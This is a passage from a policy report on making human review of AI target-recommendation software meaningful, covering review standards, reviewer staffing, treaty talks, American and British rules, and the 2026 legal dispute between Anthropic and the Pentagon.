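An army can't simply add these protections. If it told a fighter that he was on a target list, he would hide. A warning before an attack helps civilians leave but doesn't give anyone a chance to dispute a listing. Complaints after a strike can bring compensation or expose a faulty procedure, though Barakat's complaint about the Barisha strike did neither.

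The civilian remedies are also often slow. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to demand a human review. But even imperfect remedies catch some of the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, its clerks notice 10 of the mistakes, and 30 of the other 90 people complain successfully. The lender corrects 40 mistakes in total. A targeting unit whose reviewers are as good as the clerks would correct only 10 of 100 mistakes. To match the lender, its reviewers would have to catch 40, all before the strike.

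## Which procedures would make human approval more than a formality?

Since people on a target list can't object before the strike, armed forces have to find any mistakes themselves. Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures. Designers should build interfaces that slow users down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they are likely to rely too much on the tool. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach "reflective skepticism", because knowing how to operate a tool doesn't prepare users to question it.

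*AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes five recommendations. Commanders should decide when, where and in what context staff may use a tool. Operators should receive thorough training, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. Units should be certified regularly and have a Responsible AI Officer, who should document the software's flaws and the users' mistakes. None of the five sets a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

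A NATO research group worked on human control for four years and published *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control over AI-Based Systems* in 2025. Under the group's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect or prevent one. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, builds on the group's work and on six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team. The table applies these six dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree, to the reviewer of the covered lorry.

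| Dimension | The reviewer's position | What might improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among possible actions | She can approve or reject, but sees no other options | Alternatives on the screen |
| Power to change the system's behaviour | She can't alter the threshold or the weights | A way to report repeated errors to whoever sets them |
| Time to decide | It depends on the queue | A limit on nominations per reviewer |
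| Understanding of the situation | She has one still image and a map | A second, independent source |
| Understanding of the system | She sees a score without its sources | The evidence behind the score |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | She doesn't know that it confuses pipe lorries with launchers | Training on its known errors |

A unit could do well on all six dimensions and still approve many wrong targets, because the dimensions describe the conditions for a good review and don't measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

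### What each review must include

A rule that an analyst must examine every target means little without a minimum standard for that review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal engagements, though it is about autonomous engagements rather than tools that recommend targets. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 specialists helped write, would require more human intervention where the risk is higher.

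For the lorry, the standard might require the reviewer to open the drone film and the radar trace, note when someone last saw the vehicle, and write down one innocent explanation and the evidence against it. The approval button would stay inactive until she had finished these steps, and the film would have shown her the irrigation pipes. There is no direct evidence that such a standard works in targeting, and a tired reviewer could paste the same innocent explanation into 40 files. The AutoPractices Project warns of a similar problem in testing, where staff may work through legal and ethical checklists just to get a system delivered.

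A standard could also require approvers to check each nomination against a source it didn't use. At a 2023 panel, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended cross-checking so that users don't rely on the machine's output alone (Woodcock 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). The case for this is mostly mathematical. In the earlier example, checking with a second drone removed nine in ten mistakes, while looking again at the same picture removed few. The rule would have to define independence by where the information came from, or two reports from one informant would satisfy it.

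Confirming targets with a second source also takes more resources than any other safeguard. At 15 minutes of drone time each, 300 nominations a day would take 75 flying hours, or slightly more than three drones over the area around the clock. An army short of drones could reserve them for nominations that rest on a single sensor or involve a target among civilians.

### Deciding before seeing the score

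A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the machine's score can't anchor on it. The idea comes from research on civilian decision aids. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes for meals. One design made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

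Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a commander who lets users choose the interface may end up with the least protective one.

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the machine's may still abandon it. In the robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, most participants gave up their first answer when the machine disagreed, though they couldn't look at the image again. Recording a judgement first probably works best when reviewers can go back to the evidence.

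A reviewer working through a target list knows that the software nominated every object on it, even if the screen hides scores such as 0.86. Staff could remove that clue by mixing in objects that the software rejected. If these made up one in five cases, a list of 300 nominations would grow to 375 cases, giving reviewers 25% more to check.

Slowing every decision may be unnecessary. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes automated warnings that pause an engagement when they detect a risk factor. After the Minab strike, some experts want targets automatically compared with maps of schools, which would work this way. But if most warnings are false, staff will learn to dismiss them.

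### Showing what the software left out

Being sceptical of the targets on the screen doesn't help a reviewer notice those the software left out. At the 2023 panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how soldiers work with machines, suggested that a system present several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The AutoPractices Project also favours screens that show several options, along with the data points that led the software to a target, but warns against overloading users.

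For the commander with 15 minutes of fuel, the display could also show the radio relay on the empty hill, which ranked twelfth, and the option of waiting until the market closes. This would help her meet the legal duty to choose the target that endangers civilians less when two targets offer a similar military advantage. So far, both proposals rest on expert opinion.

Showing rejected candidates also carries a risk. A reviewer who sees 50 men just below the threshold might add some of them to the list, where they would be the names with the weakest evidence. It therefore makes sense to show commanders alternatives to a strike, and to show rejected candidates only to auditors who check what the software misses.

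### A second reviewer

A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first misses. Breast cancer screening programmes in several countries have two radiologists read each X-ray, and the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches. In targeting, the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's decision, because a junior officer may otherwise copy a senior one.

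Suppose that 30 of 300 nominations are wrong, and that 20 of these errors are visible in the evidence on the screen. One reviewer catches 60% of the visible errors, or 12. If a second reviewer independently catches 60%, together they catch 84%, or about 17. Both reviewers miss the other ten errors because they have no evidence of them. If each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 270 genuine targets, requiring both to approve raises the number of genuine targets rejected from about 14 to 26.

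Adding a second reviewer doubles the review hours and, in this example, prevents five more mistakes. An army that can make only one improvement should probably give the first reviewer better evidence.

### How many reviewers an army would need

Limiting how many proposed targets each reviewer handles keeps reviewers from spending less time on each one as the list grows. The AutoPractices Project includes limits on the overall speed of decision-making among its safeguards and suggests that designers model users' stress and fatigue. Airlines restrict pilots' duty hours to reduce fatigue.

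No rule specifies how long a review should take, but the staff time needed for any given review length is easy to calculate. Reviewing 300 nominations a day at 30 minutes each would take 150 reviewer-hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts, with each reviewer handling at most 16 per shift. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish all 300 in under two hours.

| Nominations a day | Hours at 20 seconds each | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 30 minutes each |
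|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 | 25 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 83 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 28 | 417 | 2,500 |

If reviewers work five days a week and, allowing for breaks, spend six hours of each eight-hour shift reviewing, 300 nominations a day require about 35 reviewers, or 70 with a second reviewer for each target. That is a modest number for a large army. An army that had saved even 200 posts by adopting targeting software could assign 35 people to review.

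Officials have claimed that Maven has the capacity for 5,000 nominations a day. Reviewing each one for thirty minutes would take about 313 eight-hour shifts every day. An army that can't staff those shifts has to leave most nominations unattacked or accept shorter reviews, and a limit would force it to make that choice openly. A limit would also mean that some genuine targets move away while awaiting review.

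### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

A unit rarely learns which of its approvals were wrong, so it can't calculate how many errors its reviewers catch. Airport security gets around this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A targeting unit could do the same with invented nominations, such as a file on a man whose supposed phone turns out, on a closer reading, to be his brother's.

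If six of the 300 daily cases were false ones of this kind, the unit would have about 100 results after 17 days. If reviewers caught 70 of those 100, their true catch rate for such cases, allowing for chance, would probably be between 61% and 79%. Six cases from a single day would be too few for a useful estimate. Reviewing six cases at 30 minutes each would take three reviewer-hours a day.

Inserting more cases might also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. But six extra errors a day would hardly change how rare errors are, so the main benefit at that rate is the measurement.

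The invented files have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, or the test will make reviewers look better than they are. They must also never reach a weapon, so the software should withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer decides and keep its coordinates out of any system that firing units can read. Some inserted cases should be genuine targets from old, closed files, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. These results would give CSET's regular certification a concrete measure of reviewers' performance.

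Logs let investigators reconstruct a decision. They could record how long each nomination stayed open, which evidence the reviewer looked at, the threshold in force and the reason for every refusal. The AutoPractices Project wants armed forces to decide before development begins how they will trace decisions, and to have independent experts audit systems without relying on vendors' claims. Boardman and McNeish also propose reviews after use and a way for staff to report mistakes and loss of control.

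A log is useful only if someone reads it, and nobody read the analyst's note about the school in Minab. Reviewers can also fake time on screen by leaving a file open. Auditors would do better to reopen a random sample of approvals, including those nobody has complained about. For a daily list of 300, checking one in 50 would mean six cases, or 12 hours of work at two hours each.

The Responsible AI Officer that CSET proposes, modelled on existing safety programmes, could organise this. The officer would belong to the unit under review, so it matters that CSET wants incidents reported to a higher authority as well.

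### Training and the right to refuse

The West Point experiment and the studies Green cites suggest that training may reduce automation bias but doesn't reliably remove it. General warnings may just make reviewers reject more recommendations overall, including genuine targets. More useful training would show reviewers the tool's actual mistakes, let them practise on cases with known answers and tell them the result each time. Staff would need to repeat it whenever the model changed. CSET's examinations could use the same cases, so that reviewers qualified by finding errors rather than by recalling the manual.

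A reviewer's skill is of little use if refusing a target damages their career. Amoroso and colleagues want clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and these should cover the officers who set the threshold and the pace as well as the reviewer. Militaries could go further and protect those who refuse, by requiring superiors to give written reasons for overruling a refusal and by no longer judging staff by the number of targets they approve. Under a related practice in American civil aviation, people who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties.

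In the earlier blame calculation, a reviewer who expected equal blame for both mistakes would have a personal reason to approve targeting anyone with more than a 50% chance of being a fighter. For her to adopt a commander's threshold of 80%, she would have to expect four times as much blame for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal. Superiors would therefore need to investigate careless approvals as well as tolerate refusals.

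Some reviewers might refuse targets to avoid hard decisions, and a launcher they wrongly spare can fire again. The inserted genuine targets would help identify reviewers who refuse too readily.

### The objection that slower review loses battles

These procedures take time, and armies bought the software largely for its speed. A rocket crew can fire and drive off within minutes. If review takes half an hour, the launcher may be gone, and its next salvo may kill soldiers or civilians whom a quicker strike would have saved. An enemy that skips such reviews can also strike first. War on the Rocks accepts that existing review processes can't keep up with AI-enabled targeting, but concludes that armies should redesign oversight rather than abandon it.

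A 30-minute review delays each target by 30 minutes, but if enough reviewers work in parallel, an army can still attack as many targets in a day. For many targets the delay hardly matters. American planning for routine air sorties takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who hope that AI will shorten it. They list pressure to cut the time or people devoted to complex judgements among the risks, and say that speeding up a process seldom improves operations much unless oversight and validation also change.

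**Triage by urgency.** An army can reserve quick reviews for targets that are about to fire or disappear. If 30 of 300 nominations are urgent and get two minutes each, and the rest get 30 minutes each, the total is 136 hours instead of 150. Triage therefore saves little staff time, but it removes the delay where delay could lead to deaths. To keep staff from calling everything urgent, the deadline should depend on something the enemy is doing, never on the length of the queue, and a named officer should record it.

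**Raising the threshold for nominations gives reviewers fewer names to check, and a larger share of them are correct.** Suppose a unit used to get 300 nominations a day, of which 225 were correct, and now gets 150, of which 141 are correct. At half an hour per name, review time falls from 150 hours to 75, and the number of wrong names falls from 75 to 9. The unit also gives up 84 genuine targets a day, which is a real military loss. But if reviewers had only seconds for each name on the longer list, they would have approved most of the 75 mistakes, and each would have used up a bomb and a sortie.

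Staff can verify bridges, bases and depots months before fighting starts, without time pressure, which leaves them more time for mobile targets once it does. The weakness of this approach showed at Minab, where the old record still looked valid after the site had changed. Every verified entry should therefore have an expiry date, and staff should briefly recheck it before a strike.

The three replies don't cover every case. A missile descending on an airfield may leave ten seconds, which is too short for a considered review under any procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that AI models are most fragile, and automation bias most intense, in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible, as in close-range air defence, and that people must then exercise control beforehand, by limiting the area, the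 duration and the permitted actions and by planning for legal and moral complications. The careful review then has to happen when officers set those limits, and an investigator should look there for the human decision, since the operator's click adds little to it.

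## Who could set control requirements for these tools?

Minimum review times, second sources and test cases will remain suggestions unless somebody with authority over armed forces requires them. Treaty negotiators, national governments and software suppliers could all do so, but they have so far written most of their strict rules for autonomous weapons, not for tools that recommend targets.

### Three options for states

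In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found that no international forum was dedicated to decision-support tools. Their SIPRI report sets out three ways states could respond.

States could add AI decision-support tools to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. This would save money, and diplomats in those talks have spent more than a decade discussing how people work with automated weapons. But they mostly avoid distinguishing between weapons that use AI and weapons that don't, whereas concerns about decision-support tools are largely about AI and the data it uses. The tools also do much more than targeting, including logistics and conflict forecasting, so negotiators would have to either cover only the few that most resemble autonomous weapons or widen the talks until they became superficial.

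A second option is a separate process in the UN General Assembly, at the international summits on military AI known as REAIM, or in a new working group under the weapons convention. It could take up questions that the weapons talks have largely neglected, such as whether the mass surveillance behind a target score violates human rights law. However, a new forum would need time to agree on its scope and build expertise, and its rules could conflict with those for autonomous weapons. A Patriot battery might fall under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode.

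States could also set no requirements specific to these tools and rely on general commitments about military AI. This is the most flexible option, but the commitments would probably be too general for a commander to use in deciding whether 20 seconds is enough to review a name.

Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three and recommend that states consider a dedicated process. Their objection about scope seems manageable because negotiators could limit a rule to software that nominates targets or matches them with weapons. Negotiators may find it harder to get the countries that use such software to agree.

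### The Geneva talks

The UN expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening, even if someone set the target parameters beforehand. A drone that an officer sends out to destroy any radar it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon, unless an operator must approve each radar.

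The definition is less clear about a system that attacks unless somebody objects. For example, software might display a target and attack it after 30 seconds if the operator does nothing. The system would then have completed all three tasks without her, so the definition seems to cover it. A government could reply that her chance to object is a form of intervention.

Several measures in the draft would suit decision-support tools well:

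- **Limits on scale.** States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. For a nomination tool, the equivalent would be a limit on names per reviewer.
- **Review of modifications.** States should check any change that significantly affects how a system identifies or selects targets. A lower confidence threshold would be such a change.
- **Automation bias.** States should prevent and reduce it as far as possible. This matters at least as much for a reviewer with a list of 300 names as for someone supervising an autonomous weapon.
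- **Military objects only.** States should restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, which would rule out people as targets. Applied to decision-support tools, this would ban software like Lavender altogether.

Governments that accept the last measure for weapons may well refuse it for software, because armies fighting armed groups rely on identifying individuals. According to a UN transcript, one delegation at the group's final session in September 2026 said it was particularly important to keep the provisions on legal review, including for modified systems. It also supported the provisions on automation bias.

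Many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns internationally for such a treaty. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed negotiations, Anews reported.

The November review conference still produced only the two-year extension. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure. The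 experts can recommend under the new mandate whether their instrument should become a binding protocol.

States at the conference argued about binding rules for autonomous weapons, so their positions don't show which states would accept rules for decision-support tools. But the United States and Israel use the best-documented decision-support tools, and either could stop the talks from covering them. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Israel have joined neither treaty.

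### Broader agreements on military AI

Agreements about military AI as a whole do reach decision-support tools, but none of them is binding.

| Instrument | Does it reach decision-support tools? | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert group's report, September 2026 | Not if a person must approve each target | The group adopted it by consensus |
| General Assembly Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Yes, as one use of military AI | Russia and North Korea voted against it |
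| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | Yes, as one use of military AI | About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Yes, by name | The United States launched it, and Russia and China have not joined |

The Netherlands and South Korea led the work on Resolution 79/239, which asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on military AI. Several organisations discussed decision-support tools in their submissions, and Ingvild Bode and colleagues devoted their whole submission to them. The ICRC and campaigners in New Zealand stressed that people must keep their agency when using military AI, including these tools. A follow-up resolution in December 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva but gave no mandate to negotiate.

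The REAIM blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including human judgement and control over the use of force. It doesn't specify what a reviewer must see or how much time she needs. Support has since weakened. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

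The Political Declaration is more specific on one point. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, to reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment is loose enough that a state could meet it with a one-hour lecture. Still, the declaration and the blueprint show that dozens of governments have already accepted that human control is an issue beyond autonomous weapons. That would help anyone proposing a more detailed rule.

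### American and British rules

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find possible targets and point them out to the operator.

The directive therefore covers some software that recommends targets, such as the software built into a Patriot, when the weapon is in manual mode. Whether it covers Maven is less clear, because the directive is about weapon systems and Maven is a separate platform that passes approved targets to many different units. Even if lawyers decided that it applied, "appropriate levels" sets no minimum for a review. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again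 before use, while semi-autonomous ones do not. A developer can therefore avoid the strictest check by including an approval button, even if the person pressing it has no time to think.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 is mainly about adopting AI faster. One of its projects uses AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. The memorandum also requires procurement officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days, which limits how far suppliers can restrict what the military does with their products.

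Congress could set a standard that binds the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports might reveal faults in a model, but a supplier would rarely know that a reviewer had approved the wrong house as a target. Requiring the units that use the tools to report incidents would reveal more.

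Britain has a wider rule, the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable AI in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, and requires senior officers to take responsibility for it. The directive therefore applies whether or not a platform like Maven counts as a weapon, but it doesn't limit how many targets a reviewer may handle.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

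In 2026, a supplier tried to keep limits on how an armed force used its AI. Anthropic's Claude models were already in wide use at the Pentagon, for work that included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, according to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

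According to a later court petition by Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the contract at stake was worth up to $200 million.

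The talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
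| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised uses |
| Position in late November | The court has permanently blocked it | It remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

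The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found its security rationale inconsistent with the record. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about motive, but the question under their statute was what Anthropic does to Claude, regardless of its reasons, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Neither court had to decide how much control people should have over a strike.

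As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bind other federal agencies. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

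### Why Anthropic's limit did not cover recommended targets

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's conditions, Claude could still have summarised the intelligence on the covered lorry, ranked the lorry above other vehicles and drafted a case for attacking it. A reviewer would then have approved the strike after 20 seconds. The limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied, because a person approved it. The limit would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab either, where people also approved the target.

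Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sought assurances about certain "lethal decision-making applications without clearly defined human oversight". That condition could cover decision-support tools, depending on what counts as clearly defined oversight. It isn't one of the two limits in Anthropic's petition, so either the company dropped this demand or the article describes the same two limits more broadly.

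The company's general rules are stricter than those two limits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans developing or operating software for weapons functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also lists battlefield management among the prohibited forms of tracking people without their consent. Software that nominates people for attack would probably violate both rules. However, Anthropic can agree on different terms with government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, so these bans may not apply to the customers most likely to select military targets.

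This may explain a complaint by the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications". He seems to have meant the general policy, since neither of the two limits would have barred battlefield management with a person approving each strike.

OpenAI, one of the likely replacements for Claude in Maven, has similar terms. Its July 2026 principles bar the Pentagon from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second restriction could matter for target lists, depending on what "automated" means. If it means what the EU's top court said in the SCHUFA case, a score that nearly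 always settles the outcome is an automated decision even if somebody signs it. On a literal reading, a reviewer clicking once to approve the decision would be enough to avoid the restriction.

A supplier could write a better condition. Anthropic's policy already requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendations on matters such as credit and medical treatment, with authority to change them. A contract for targeting software could require the same, along with a minimum review time and access to the evidence. But the supplier would need logs to know whether the army complied, and an army is unlikely to share them. The army could also buy from a competitor with looser terms. The Pentagon's objection that companies shouldn't set military policy has some merit, because voters can't remove a company's executives. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions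 but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

### New rules or existing law

The ICRC and campaigners have put most of their effort into a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would not have changed the lorry's nomination. For decision-support tools, the ICRC has made the narrower proposal that states legally review those that are built into weapon platforms or influence how forces use weapons.

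Amoroso and colleagues' reworked requirement could provide wording for a broader rule, if negotiators added the limit on scale that it lacks.

A government can respond that existing law is enough. The expert group's 2025 draft affirms that international humanitarian law governs all weapons and methods of warfare, including future ones. Commanders must already do everything feasible to verify a target, so an army that limits reviewers to 20 seconds for its own convenience may be breaking the law. A new treaty could even weaken this duty. If it required "appropriate human review", a commander who had provided some review might claim to have done enough, even though Article 57 requires more.

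This is a good argument against a vaguely worded treaty but a weaker one against specific procedures, because existing law has no rules on who may lower a threshold, which records an army must keep or how it should test its reviewers. Lawyers could fill part of this gap with an expert manual on how the duty to verify applies to target nominations, much as the *Tallinn Manual* did for cyber operations. The manual would not be binding, but states could copy its rules into their own.

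Governments can also act on their own. The Pentagon could extend Directive 3000.09 to any software that nominates targets, whether or not it is part of a weapon, and require commanders to set a minimum review time and an error tolerance in writing. This change would not need a treaty or a vote in Congress, but a later defense secretary could reverse it just as easily.
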